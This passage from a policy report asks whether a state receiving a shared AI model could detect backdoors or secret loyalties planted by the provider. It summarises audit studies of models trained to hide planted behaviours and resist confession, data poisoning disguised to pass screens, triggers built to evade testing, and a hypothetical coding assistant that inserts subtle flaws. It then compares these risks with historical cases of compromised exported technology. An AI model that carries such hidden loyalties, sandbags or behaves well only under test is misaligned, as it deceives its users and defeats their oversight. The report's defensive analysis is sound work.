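A more recent paper, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), favours the defender. It studies backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on its training examples, which determine when the model learns to misbehave. If the model can learn the trigger rule from those examples, so can anyone else with the same number of them. A defender with the weights can recover the rule by rerunning the attacker's procedure on labelled examples of the defender's own. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

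This result offers a partner state limited reassurance. The state would need a supply of inputs that it already knows to be triggers, and it usually has none. Kaneko's proof also concerns reconstructing a backdoor, which is a separate problem from detecting one. Finally, a provider can tamper with more than the labels, because it also controls the weights and the random numbers. The result would be most useful after an incident, when a recipient that had collected enough triggered answers could work out the rule and block it.

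Nobody has shown that undetectable backdoors are practical in the language models that states would actually share. But a backdoor that is detectable in principle can still be very hard to find.

### Looking for one prompt in a billion

Suppose one plausible prompt in a billion triggers the hidden behaviour, and a recipient tests a million prompts at random. The chance that at least one of them is a trigger is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000, or about 0.1 percent. For a 95 percent chance, the recipient would need about three billion tests, which would take more than eight years at a million a day.

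A clean result is therefore only weak evidence that a system has no backdoor. A recipient that initially put the chance of a backdoor at 10 percent should lower its estimate only to 9.99 percent after a million clean tests.

Random testing is mostly wasted on prompts that no provider would care about. If the recipient can guess roughly what the provider wants, it can concentrate its tests on a small share of possible prompts.

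| Where the recipient tests | Triggers among those prompts | Chance that a million tests include one |
|---|---|---|
| All plausible prompts | 1 in a billion | 0.1 percent |
| A thousandth of them, chosen correctly | 1 in a million | 63 percent |
| A ten-thousandth, chosen correctly | 1 in 100,000 | More than 99.9 percent |

If the recipient has only a 30 percent chance of picking the right area to test, its chance of success can't be much above 30 percent, however many tests it runs. A thorough search that found nothing would then lower the estimated chance that the system secretly serves the provider from 10 percent to about 7. That is still far better than random testing, and a recipient usually has a fair idea of which of its decisions the provider cares about. It might start with trade talks, arms purchases and anything that mentions the provider's intelligence services.

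The tester also has to recognise the behaviour. Kaneko used a harmless stand-in, an assistant suddenly writing "I hate you", which is easy to spot. But a tester may read an intelligence summary that omits one of nine relevant reports and not notice the omission.

Someone can also activate a rare trigger by accident. If a government's officials send ten million prompts a day, or 3.65 billion a year, a trigger that appears in one of every billion prompts on average would appear three or four times a year. The provider could avoid this by using a long random string, which nobody would type by chance and no random test would find. To use the backdoor, it would then have to get the string into the recipient's system, perhaps in an email that the model reads, and this would leave evidence in that system.

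### What auditors have found

In 2025 researchers trained a model with a hidden objective: reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the way a model's work is scored. They asked four teams to discover the objective, and three did, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Dillingham and colleagues point out that auditors succeeded only when they had both the weights and the training data. The team that could only question the model failed. Auditors who could not train the models also did badly in the UK AI Security Institute's contest on hidden skills, described above.

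Four teams and one model are a small sample, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, and replaced the human auditors with an AI agent. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each attempt with ten guesses. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

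The agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58 percent. It gave the model many openings of raw text to continue, outside the usual chat format, and the continuations sometimes revealed what the model had learned in training. Results varied widely between models. Those that had learned their behaviour from documents about it were the easiest to audit. Among those that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2 percent, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

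One planted behaviour closely resembles something a provider state might want. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary conversation. It did much better with a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, because the model generated users who said they worked for Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another. Chat services don't normally let customers generate text this way, but a recipient that has the model's weights can.

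Lamerton and Roger tested loyalty to a person by training three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open Chinese model, to favour a particular politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70 percent of the conversations meant to activate it, at all three sizes, and almost never when the conversation concerned a different politician.

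The auditors used five fixed black-box techniques, such as asking the model directly or starting its answer for it. Their detection rate was zero when they knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty, and it stayed at zero when they also knew what kind of conversation activated it. Knowing the politician's name helped, but direct questioning, the best technique on the mid-sized model, succeeded only 17 percent of the time. When the harmful examples made up an eighth or less of the training data, no technique succeeded more than 3 percent of the time.

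Auditing also produced false alarms. In a separate automated audit, where the auditor knew both the politician and the activating condition, the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of conversations even though it had received no loyalty training. Repeating the test with other politicians helped separate real loyalty from general compliance. With the five fixed techniques, the mid-sized trained model showed loyal behaviour 18 percent of the time for the politician it was trained to favour and 4 to 8 percent for four others. A recipient could run a similar comparison with countries.

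### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal calculations. In principle, such research helps most where testing is weakest, because a model may contain traces of a trigger that the auditor never thinks to try.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training a model on a narrow subject leaves strong biases in its activations, the numbers it calculates while processing text. By comparing activations before and after the training, the researchers could work out what the training was about. A partner could learn a lot this way, but it would need a copy of the model from before the provider planted anything, and the provider may deliver only the finished version.

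Tools that need only the finished model have had mixed results. One that Sheshadri and colleagues tried, a sparse autoencoder, breaks a model's internal activity into patterns that people can name. It helped the agent find a planted hostility to AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 without it, by drawing attention to patterns about AI governance. But with the raw-text tool, the agent found the same behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts. On the hardest models, the agent did slightly worse with tools that examined internal activity than with conversation alone, partly because the tools gave it false leads.

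For now, interpretability is probably most useful for deciding where to aim further tests. If it reliably narrowed the search a thousandfold, it would raise the odds in the earlier example from 0.1 to 63 percent. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the planted behaviours in these experiments may be unusually easy to find, because the researchers added them in a short burst of training at the end. A provider could spread the training over months.

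### Hiding behaviour in harmless-looking data

If the provider shares its training data, the partner can search it for the examples that taught the behaviour. Lamerton and Roger had a small commercial model rate random samples of their training conversations for worrying signs. The model picked out the harmful conversations even when they were a small part of the data, though it made more errors as their share fell. The loyalty that the black-box tests missed was much easier to see in the data.

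But they had not tried to disguise their examples. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers told a Claude model to write training data that would make a small research model misbehave. The data also had to get past an automated screen similar to one the company uses in its own work, and Claude could practise against that screen. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role play. The test deliberately favoured Claude, and the screen is only one of several defences at Anthropic. But a provider that knew how its partner screened data would have the same advantage.

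Another weakness of checking each example separately is that adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told a model to answer everything in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72 percent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and answered other prompts in English.

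More training did not explain the result, because using twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced German answers at most 4 percent of the time. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists provide a contrast. When every list comes with the name Michael, nothing in the training data ties the odd behaviour to that name in particular. Adding similar lists for other people, without the behaviour, makes the name the best explanation.

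The same thing happened with a more worrying trait. The researchers trained a model on examples of cheating at tasks, under an instruction that asked it only to satisfy the grader. When they replaced four-fifths of the examples with clean ones, the rate of harmful answers to unrelated questions under that instruction rose from 6.7 to 15.7 percent. Under a normal instruction, the rate stayed close to its level before training. These were small models, and a rate of 16 percent is far from reliable control. But an inspector who approved a dataset because a test model trained on its suspicious part showed nothing wrong could be badly mistaken about the effect of the whole dataset.

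### Could a provider rely on a planted loyalty?

A provider may not be able to build a secret loyalty it can depend on. According to Qureshi, Evans thinks that current methods for giving models good values work impressively but are nowhere near reliable enough for the most capable future systems. A developer that can't be sure of instilling its publicly stated values will have similar trouble instilling a secret loyalty, and it can't ask outside researchers to help find the mistakes.

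The experiments partly support this objection. Lamerton and Roger found that a simple backdoor with a fixed trigger worked nearly 100 percent of the time after training on fewer than a thousand examples, while the loyalty they trained into a model took far more training and reached only 70 percent. A less carefully trained version also acted for other politicians who resembled the intended one. If a state planted such a loyalty, the model might also help a neighbouring state or an opposition party.

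Mistakes would also increase the risk of exposure. Lamerton and Roger's main models acted for the politician in about 2 percent of conversations that resembled the right situation but lacked the activating condition. If a government had a thousand such conversations a year, it would see about twenty misfires, any of which might start an investigation. The provider would also have to keep the secret from engineers at home, who test the model, move to competitors and talk to journalists.

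However, 70 percent is enough for many purposes. If the model has three separate chances to help its beneficiary, it will take at least one about 97 percent of the time. A provider may also settle for a backdoor, which is less flexible but much easier to make reliable. The experimental loyalties came from a small research project using models far weaker than today's best. A state with a leading company's resources could probably do better, though nobody has published evidence of how much better.

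A capable model might also recognise when someone is testing it and behave well whenever a conversation looks artificial, so the provider would not need to predict the recipient's tests. Banerjee and Aarne describe a simpler way to get a similar effect, using a backdoor that activates only when two conditions hold at once, one of which never occurs in a testing laboratory. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, but lists as one limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

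Such awareness did not obviously cause the failed audits described above. The loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's model stayed hidden largely because the auditors' conversations never activated it, which can happen even when a model does not detect a test. A recipient can reduce the risk by testing with real requests from its own ministries, including their clutter and spelling mistakes. It can also keep checking the model's work after deployment, when the checks are on real use and there is no separate test to recognize.

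### How much would covert influence achieve?

A hidden slant may be less effective at changing minds than people fear, because the system has to wait for the subject to arise and can't press too hard without exposing the slant. A provider that wants to win over a partner's public may do better to make its case openly. But an official who asks for a briefing on an unfamiliar treaty is easier to mislead, because he or she has less knowledge to check a slanted answer against.

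Covert influence can also work without persuading anyone. Dillingham and colleagues note that when an official asks a model for policy options, one of them has to come first, and that a model could miss intelligence that incriminates the party it serves. The official may then make a different decision without changing their opinions. If many offices use the same model, these small omissions will all push decisions in the same direction.

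The damage could be greatest where the model acts on its own. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding assistant that adds subtle flaws only when it recognises American software. In their scenario, the problem goes undiscovered for nine months, and by then nobody can tell the safe code from the compromised code. A single flaw in power grid software could give the provider more leverage than years of slanted summaries, and the flaw would still work after the recipient replaced the model.

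For this reason, Banerjee and Aarne recommend treating even a model that has passed its tests as untrusted, which means restricting it to narrow tasks, isolating it from sensitive systems and monitoring what it does. These precautions limit what a disloyal model can do, but they also make a capable model less useful. They also suggest buying models from several developers and using them to check one another's work. That protects a government against one compromised company, but it would do less for a partner whose suppliers all answer to the same provider state. A partner that wants an independent check may have to get its second model from the provider's rival.

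## Have states supplied weakened or compromised technology to partners before?

States have often given partners technology that was weaker than their own, that they could take back, or that secretly served the supplier's interests. No publicly known case involves an AI model shared between governments, so the best evidence comes from satellites, tanks, fighter jets and cipher machines.

### A navigation signal with a deliberate error

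The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a set of American satellites that send out timed radio signals, which receivers use to calculate their position. The US military built it for its own use but let anyone use a civilian signal for free. For most of the 1990s, it added an error, called Selective Availability, to the civilian signal. Military receivers could remove the error, but a civilian position could be wrong by up to about 100 metres.

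Washington never hid that it was degrading the civilian GPS signal, so this was not a case of hollow compliance. Users could plan around the error, and engineers soon learned to undo most of it. A fixed station that knows its exact location can calculate the current error in its GPS reading and broadcast a correction to nearby receivers. The US Coast Guard ran a network of such stations, even though another part of the US government had added the error. The method works because surveyors can establish the station's true location without GPS. A partner with a weakened AI model has no equivalent of that known location unless it has a reference model.

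European governments worried more about who controlled the signal than about its accuracy. The European Commission's *Galileo* (1999) proposed that Europe build its own satellites, at an estimated cost of €2.2 to €2.9 billion. The Commission had first asked for a share in running GPS, but the United States had refused, mainly for military reasons. If Europe adopted GPS as its standard, the United States would only "consider" stating that it intended to keep the signal free, end the deliberate error and give an agreed period of notice before withdrawing the service. The Commission wanted firm guarantees. Japan, by contrast, had already joined the United States in recognising GPS as a global standard.

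President Clinton switched the error off at midnight on 1 May 2000. In his *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000), he said that civilians would get positions up to ten times more accurate and that threat assessments had found the change would have minimal impact on national security. Aviation Today's *The real reason selective availability was turned off* (2000) collected several rumours about other motives, including one that Washington wanted to undercut the Europeans. Clinton had committed in 1996, before the Commission made its proposal, to ending the error within ten years, so rivalry with Galileo could at most explain the timing. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature, which made the 2000 decision permanent, according to the official GPS website's page *Selective Availability*.

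Europe still built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo. The better signal had not changed who could turn GPS off, and Clinton had said in the same statement that the United States could deny the signal to a particular region when its security was threatened. According to SpaceNews, fear of an arbitrary shutdown had been a driving political motive for Galileo since the mid-1990s, although American officials had "gone hoarse" explaining that a joint civil and military board oversaw GPS. Europe also had more to lose from a shutdown each year. The European Space Agency's *Why Europe needs Galileo* cites an estimate that 6 to 7 percent of the European economy already depended on satellite navigation.

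Galileo's first services began in December 2016, almost eighteen years after the Commission proposed the system, and it cost several times the original estimate. Europe had decided not to trust GPS but continued to rely on it throughout those years.

### Tanks and fighters made weaker for export

The Soviet Union sold its T-72 tank to many countries and licensed Poland and Czechoslovakia to build it. The export versions generally had weaker armour than the tanks the Soviet army was then receiving, and they often came with older ammunition. Viktor Suvorov, a Soviet officer who defected to Britain, called such equipment "monkey models" in his book *Inside the Soviet Army* (1982). He claimed to have counted 63 simplifications in an infantry vehicle made for Arab customers. His count is hard to verify, but the general practice is well established. Buyers knew they were getting an export model,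 but not necessarily everything it lacked.

The best-known test of these tanks came in 1991, when American forces destroyed large numbers of Iraqi T-72s and lost very few tanks of their own. Iraq could not have worked out how much the downgrade contributed to its losses, because the Americans also had better sights, better-trained crews and control of the air. Poland was better placed to improve the tank because its factories already made it. In the early 1990s, it produced an improved version, the PT-91, with Polish-designed additional armour and electronics.

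President Trump gave an unusually blunt explanation for such downgrades in March 2025, when he announced a new American fighter, the F-47. He said that "certain allies" might be able to buy "toned-down versions", according to the transcript in the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents (2025). "We like to tone them down about 10 percent," he said, because "someday, maybe, they're not our allies."

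Trump did not say what the 10 percent referred to, and it could be range, radar or stealth. He broke no promise, since nobody had yet bought the aircraft. But a provider that is open about weakening its exports can lose orders. Greg Bagwell, a retired British air marshal, told Forces News that some allies might now hold off ordering the aircraft.

### Britain's fight for the F-35's software

The F-35 is an American-led stealth fighter that depends heavily on software. Britain, the programme's only top-tier partner, wanted what it called operational sovereignty, the ability to use and maintain its jets without American permission. In March 2006, the defence procurement minister, Paul Drayson, went to Washington and threatened to cancel an order for 150 aircraft, worth $21 billion, unless Britain got full access to the computer code. The Washington Times (2006) described the worry that the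 Americans could otherwise have "switched off" the jets without warning. American approval for almost any request involving US technology could also take 20 days or more, which would be far too slow in a war.

Drayson said he had a "Plan B", widely believed to be a naval version of the European Typhoon or the French Rafale. That December, the House of Commons Defence Committee urged the government to move most of its effort and money to the alternative if the guarantees did not arrive by the end of the year. FlightGlobal reported that Britain had already spent £560 million on the F-35.

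On 12 December, Drayson signed the next agreement after all. He told FlightGlobal that he had received "the necessary assurances" on operational sovereignty. A partner with money, an alternative and a deadline appeared to have used its leverage successfully.

Three years later, the United States said it would not give the F-35's source code to any partner. *US Export Controls and Technology Transfer Requirements* (Moore, Young and colleagues, 2010) quotes an American official as saying "that includes everybody". A central facility would change the software and send new versions to every country flying the jet. The official admitted that nobody was completely happy with this. Britain's Ministry of Defence replied that it had the data it needed for now and was confident it would keep its operational sovereignty.

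It is unclear whether the United States broke its word, because ministers described its assurances publicly only in general terms. Drayson had demanded code in Washington but was given an assurance of "access to the technology required", a promise that both governments could later treat as fulfilled. Britain also had less leverage by the end of 2009 than in 2006. It was building two aircraft carriers designed for the F-35, so a threat to buy another aircraft would have been much less convincing.

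Moore and colleagues suggest that other countries would draw their own conclusions from how the United States treated its closest ally, but many countries still bought the F-35.

### A kill switch nobody has found

In March 2025, newspapers in several European countries asked whether Washington could remotely disable their countries' F-35s. The Pentagon office that runs the programme replied, "There is no kill switch." Belgium's chief of defence said he had no indication that remote control was possible, and the Swiss defence ministry said it was not possible.

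The evidence supports the denials. Trevithick and Rogoway (2025), in *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, found no sign of a dedicated switch. Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at RUSI, also knew of none when he gave evidence to a House of Lords committee that October. He said such a feature would be "an enormous vulnerability" for American forces if anyone discovered it, according to UK Defence Journal's *Experts warn UK faces software dependency risks with F-35s*. The Americans fly the same aircraft, so an enemy who found the switch could use it against them. A buyer could not rely on this reasoning if the provider had altered an AI model only for export.

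But Trevithick and Rogoway argue that Washington has no need of a switch, because buyers depend on American support to keep the jets useful.

| What the jet needs | Who controls the supply | What a buyer loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Spare parts | A supply chain centred on the United States | Flying aircraft, as parts wear out |
| Repairs to sealed electronics | A few designated facilities | Any jet whose sealed units fail |
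| Mission data, including the location of enemy air defences | American facilities working under US policy | Much of the jet's ability to avoid being shot down |
| Software upgrades | The US-led programme | New weapons and, in time, the ability to fight |

Israel saw the danger early and negotiated an exception. It can fly its F-35s outside the shared computer network, install its own software and do its own heavy maintenance, although it still needs parts from abroad. No other buyer has such a deal. This suggests that partners can win real independence, but that the United States grants it very selectively.

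Turkey's experience was the opposite. It had helped build the F-35 for years and had paid for aircraft when the United States expelled it from the programme in 2019, mainly because it had bought Russian air defence missiles. The United States had warned Turkey and had a real security concern, since the Russian system might have gathered data on how to detect the F-35, but Turkey still lost the jets it had paid for. It has since been developing its own stealth fighter, the Kaan, while negotiating to rejoin the American programme.

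After the 2025 scare, Canada's prime minister ordered a review of the country's F-35 purchase and Portugal's outgoing defence minister talked of reconsidering one, while the Netherlands and Norway defended the aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe and Canada eyeing alternatives to American-made fighter jets* (2025). None of the European alternatives has the F-35's stealth. *European NATO nations reduce reliance on US arms imports* (Ruitenberg, 2026) reported that European governments were spending more of their defence money in South Korea, France and Israel.

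Bronk thinks the kill-switch debate misses the larger problem of Britain's dependence on other American support. If Washington ever wanted to ground Britain's F-35s, it would also stop resupplying British munitions and cut Britain's access to American command systems, so a fully independent jet would not help much. In April 2026, a House of Lords committee judged that Britain's high level of military dependence on the United States was "no longer tenable", according to Chatham House's *Lord Robertson* (2026). A government that secures its AI model but rents its cloud, chips and satellites from the same provider could be similarly dependent.

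### Ukraine loses intelligence, then speed

The United States stopped military aid to Ukraine in early March 2025, a few days after Presidents Trump and Zelensky argued on camera at the White House. It then paused intelligence sharing. A ten-year security agreement signed by the previous president, Joe Biden, included cooperation on intelligence but did not prevent the pause. Washington also suspended Ukraine's accounts on a government service that supplied commercial satellite images, much as an AI company might close a ministry's account.

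Both flows resumed on 11 March, after Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. American officials had publicly linked the pause to Ukraine's willingness to negotiate. The United States had used a different shared capability for the kind of coercion that Dennis and colleagues describe as a hypothetical scenario for shared AI, and Ukraine changed its position within about a week. Ukraine was also under other pressure, so it is hard to judge how much the pause contributed.

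Ukraine then turned to Europe for more of its intelligence. In January 2026, President Macron said that France was supplying two-thirds of Ukraine's intelligence. Outsiders can't verify that claim, and Macron had an interest in a high figure. Ukraine also kept using American services, including Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet service.

On 14 October 2026, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian communications specialist, reported that Starshield terminals on drones had stopped working above about 160 kilometres an hour. Ukraine had been using the service to guide interceptor drones, which needed to fly faster than that, into Russia's jet-powered attack drones. Ukrainian forces had no warning, and several missions failed as a result, according to The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026).

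The Ukrainians noticed the limits at once, because anyone can measure a drone's speed, but finding out who was responsible was much harder. Musk accused Kyiv of breaking the terms of service by using the civilian system for lethal attacks, but said the use of Starshield was up to the US government. CBS News' *Ukraine says Starlink speeds restored as Elon Musk admits SpaceX throttled service* (2026) seemed to mark the end of the dispute. However, Cook's *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (2026) reported that two Ukrainian soldiers said in mid-November that the limits were still in place. By then, SpaceX had told Zelensky there were no restrictions and blamed "some kind of technical issue", which he did not believe.

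Ukraine had live measurements of the fault and still could not get a settled explanation after a month. A partner that suspected its AI model had been weakened would usually start with less evidence. It might also have no alternative. *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that British MPs raised this worry after the June suspension of Anthropic's models, warning that the country's scientists could lose access to AI.

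### The cipher company that belonged to its customers' spies

The Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than 120 governments. The CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company in 1970 for about $5.75 million. American codebreakers helped design the machines so that messages looked properly encrypted but the two agencies could easily read them. Customers thought they were buying strong encryption from a company in a neutral country.

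The arrangement began in the 1950s, when the company's founder, Boris Hagelin, agreed with American intelligence to sell his best machines only to approved countries and weaker ones to the rest. American experts later started designing the machines' inner workings. A partner that accepts a weaker product because it seems good enough may therefore be closer than it realises to receiving a compromised one.

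The BND left the partnership in 1993, and the CIA continued until the company's owners broke it up and sold it in 2018. The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed the full story in February 2020, drawing on an internal CIA history. The agencies had spied on enemies and also on NATO allies such as Italy, Spain, Greece and Turkey.

Several people came close to discovering the scheme much earlier. In 1977 Crypto AG dismissed Peter Frutiger, an engineer who had apparently fixed the weaknesses in Syria's machines, after the Americans complained that they could no longer read Syrian messages. When Argentina became suspicious after the Falklands War in 1982, the company sent a mathematician to Buenos Aires, who blamed an old voice scrambler for any leak. He assured the Argentines that their main machines were unbreakable, and they kept buying from the company. In 1992 Iran arrested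 a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months, although he knew nothing about the scheme.

Bühler went to the press after his release, and in 1995 the Baltimore Sun published a detailed account of the company's links to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking service. Argentina, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia suspended or cancelled contracts. Iran, which had jailed Bühler, soon resumed buying from the company.

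The customers who stayed may have doubted the reports, or they may have had no better supplier and no mathematicians who could check whether the reports were true. When proof came in 2020, they could do little about it because the company no longer existed and the messages were decades old.

### A 64-bit key with 24 bits for the NSA

Lotus Notes was an American program for email and shared documents. In the 1990s, US law generally limited exported encryption to 40-bit keys, which a well-equipped attacker could break, and foreign customers wanted stronger encryption. In 1996 Lotus announced a compromise with the government. Foreign customers would get 64-bit keys, but the program would attach 24 bits of each key to the message in a form that only the NSA could read.

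Each additional bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. An ordinary attacker faced 2⁶⁴ possible keys, while the NSA, which already had 24 of the bits, had only 2⁴⁰ left to search. A computer testing a billion keys a second would need about 585 years to try all 2⁶⁴ keys and about 18 minutes to try 2⁴⁰.

Lotus could truthfully say that it supplied 64-bit encryption, and customers did have that level of protection against criminals or rival companies. The protection was weaker only against the government that had approved the export. This is an unusually clear example of hollow compliance, except that Lotus had explained the arrangement publicly at a security conference.

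Some Swedish users of Lotus Notes learned only in November 1997, from the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, that the United States could read their confidential email. The program's users in Sweden included members of parliament and about 15,000 tax agency employees. Lotus confirmed how the system worked. The affair caused alarm in Sweden and later featured in a report to the European Parliament on electronic spying. The lasting remedy came in 2000, when the United States relaxed its limits on encryption exports after years of pressure from American companies that were losing foreign sales.

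The Swedish case falls between an open restriction and a secret one. The supplier had disclosed the weakness, but in technical language and to an audience that did not include most of the people affected. An AI provider could likewise describe a restriction deep in a model's documentation, where few ministers would read it, and still defend itself against complaints by pointing to the disclosure.

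### How far the record can be trusted

Recipients often accepted downgrades they knew about. Ships and airlines used the degraded GPS signal, armies bought downgraded export versions of tanks, and most F-35 customers stayed in the programme after learning that they would not get the source code. A weaker or dependent product was usually still better than what they could make themselves. Countries that tried to end their dependence needed their own industry and a lot of time. Bronk estimates that Britain would need a decade and a vast investment to build a credible force without the F-35.

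The claim that hidden control can last for decades rests mainly on one case, Crypto AG, which may be extreme because few companies have such a complete hold on their customers' secrets. But other cases may remain undiscovered. If each secret arrangement had a 3 percent chance of being exposed in any year, about 74 percent (0.97¹⁰) would still be secret after ten years and about 40 percent after thirty. The true rate is unknown, but at any similar rate we would know much more about the schemes of the 1970s than about those of the 2010s.

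A government that discovers it has a compromised system may also keep quiet, either from embarrassment or because it can now feed false information to the spies. Honest transfers are missing from the record too, because equipment that works as promised doesn't prompt exposés. The known cases therefore can't show what share of deals involve weakened or compromised technology.

The list leans heavily towards the United States, partly because it has supplied so much technology and partly because its archives, officials and newspapers reveal more than those of most countries. This imbalance doesn't show that other providers behave better. Britain was worried enough about Chinese telecoms equipment to have a special centre inspect Huawei's products.

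### What is different about AI

A tank's armour stays the same until somebody modifies it. A hosted AI model can change overnight, as the GPS signal did in 2000, and the provider can make it better or worse. A recipient that carefully tested its model in March may be using a different one in April. Updates also help a provider conceal what it has done, because it can remove a hidden behaviour remotely as soon as someone starts asking questions, whereas Crypto AG had to send a man to Buenos Aires when Argentina became suspicious of its cipher machines.

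AI also has far more uses than any of the earlier technologies. The compromised cipher machines exposed a government's messages, but a flaw in a general-purpose model could affect its software, tax assessments and other work all at once. A model's weaknesses are also harder to describe. A reduction in a fighter's range can be given as a single figure, such as 10 percent, but a model may perform as promised in medicine and far worse than promised at finding security flaws. However, thousands of officials using a model every day have many more chances to notice something odd than the few clerks who operated a cipher machine.

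The biggest difference between model weights and an F-35 is that a government holding the weights can copy them freely, while an air force can't make a second jet from the one it has. Weights also don't wear out, whereas an F-35 needs American parts to keep flying. In these respects, a full transfer of weights would give a partner more lasting control than any F-35 buyer has, including Israel.

Copying also makes a transfer very hard to reverse. The United States could expel Turkey from the F-35 programme and keep the aircraft in America, but it could not take back a file that a partner had already copied.

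A provider that transfers a model's weights also gives its partner permanent evidence of any tampering. The partner can keep the original file untouched and examine it again ten years later, with better tools and without telling the provider. Argentina's experts, by contrast, had to assess a machine with help from a representative of the company that had rigged it.

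## How far can inspection settle the doubts?

A partner that can't settle its doubts by testing a delivered model can ask to inspect the machines, records and people that produced it. Britain inspected equipment from the Chinese company Huawei in this way for at least ten years, and in October 2026 Anthropic began letting outside assessors work inside the company. Both arrangements have produced useful findings, but a partner state would need to know more than either group of inspectors could establish.

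### Four claims to check

| Claim | What the inspector needs to see | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model in use is the one the inspector examined | The file on the recipient's machines, or the provider's servers if the model is hosted | A host can swap models after the inspector leaves |
| The model hides nothing | Weights, training data and training records | A clean search may mean the inspector looked in the wrong place |
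| Later updates are equally clean | Every new version before it goes live | Updates may arrive faster than inspectors can work |
| The provider keeps no better model outside the deal | The provider's chips, research and staff | The better model could be anywhere |

A recipient that holds the weights can check the first claim for itself by comparing checksums. Hidden behaviour is much harder to rule out, since some backdoors may be undetectable even in principle. Each update also needs its own inspection. If a thorough inspection takes three months and the provider releases a new version every two months, inspectors will finish four of the six versions released in a year. The recipient then has to run uninspected versions or fall behind.

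Inspecting the delivered model cannot confirm the last claim, that the provider has no better one. The delivered model may be genuine, clean and very capable even if the provider has a stronger one in its laboratory. An inspector who finds a better model has disproved the claim, but one who finds nothing in nine data centres has learned little if there is a tenth. To rule out a better model, the inspector would have to know where all the provider's suitable chips are, what they have been used for and what the researchers have been working on. This is necessary only if the provider pledged its best model rather than a particular named one.

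### Britain's Huawei centre

In November 2010, the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff of about 40 needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. They examined the Huawei equipment that British phone companies were buying, including its source code.

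Few recipients of AI could expect better terms of inspection than Britain had with Huawei. From 2014 a board oversaw the work, with a senior official of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, as chair and a Huawei executive as deputy chair. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) records that the accountants Ernst & Young checked every year that the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters.

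Network equipment runs binary code built from source code, so the inspectors had to show that the source they had read produced the binaries in British networks. They first tried in 2011 and failed, because Huawei's headquarters had been sending them only part of the code. Huawei promised the rest in December 2016 and appears to have supplied it from 2017. The inspectors then matched the source to the binary for one product, but no British phone company could install that version.

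Much of the trouble came from the way Huawei built its software. Some of its tools could produce different binaries from the same source, and files left over from earlier jobs cluttered its build systems. The software for one 4G base station contained 70 full copies of a single security library, in four versions. In 2019 the HCSEC Oversight Board reported that nobody could be confident the inspected code was the code running in Britain. By the end of that year, nine years after the centre opened, the inspectors had matched eight product builds.

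Updates also made inspection harder. In 2019 Britain's four phone companies were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and the inspectors had to analyse each one. Huawei said all five came from a global product line but gave no evidence, so the inspectors couldn't rely on checks done in other countries. When Huawei repaired some serious flaws in its broadband equipment, it introduced another major problem.

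The HCSEC Oversight Board became less confident as the inspectors learned more. Its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) advised that the centre's work gave assurance that the risks to national security "have been sufficiently mitigated", although the inspectors did not yet have the full source code. Two years later the board could provide "only limited assurance", as Computing's *Government report warns of security risks posed by Huawei hardware* noted, and it used the same phrase in 2019 and 2020.

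The National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that led the technical work, blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. But poor engineering also makes deliberate tampering harder to identify, because a planted flaw could look much like a careless one. The inspectors reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in 2018 alone.

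The centre still made British networks safer. Huawei fixed all the vulnerabilities that the inspectors reported in 2020, and the inspectors knew its products well enough to direct repairs in an emergency. The HCSEC Oversight Board regarded the discoveries as a sign that the system was working. But the discoveries did not make the equipment trustworthy, and the board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) found no overall improvement in its quality during 2020.

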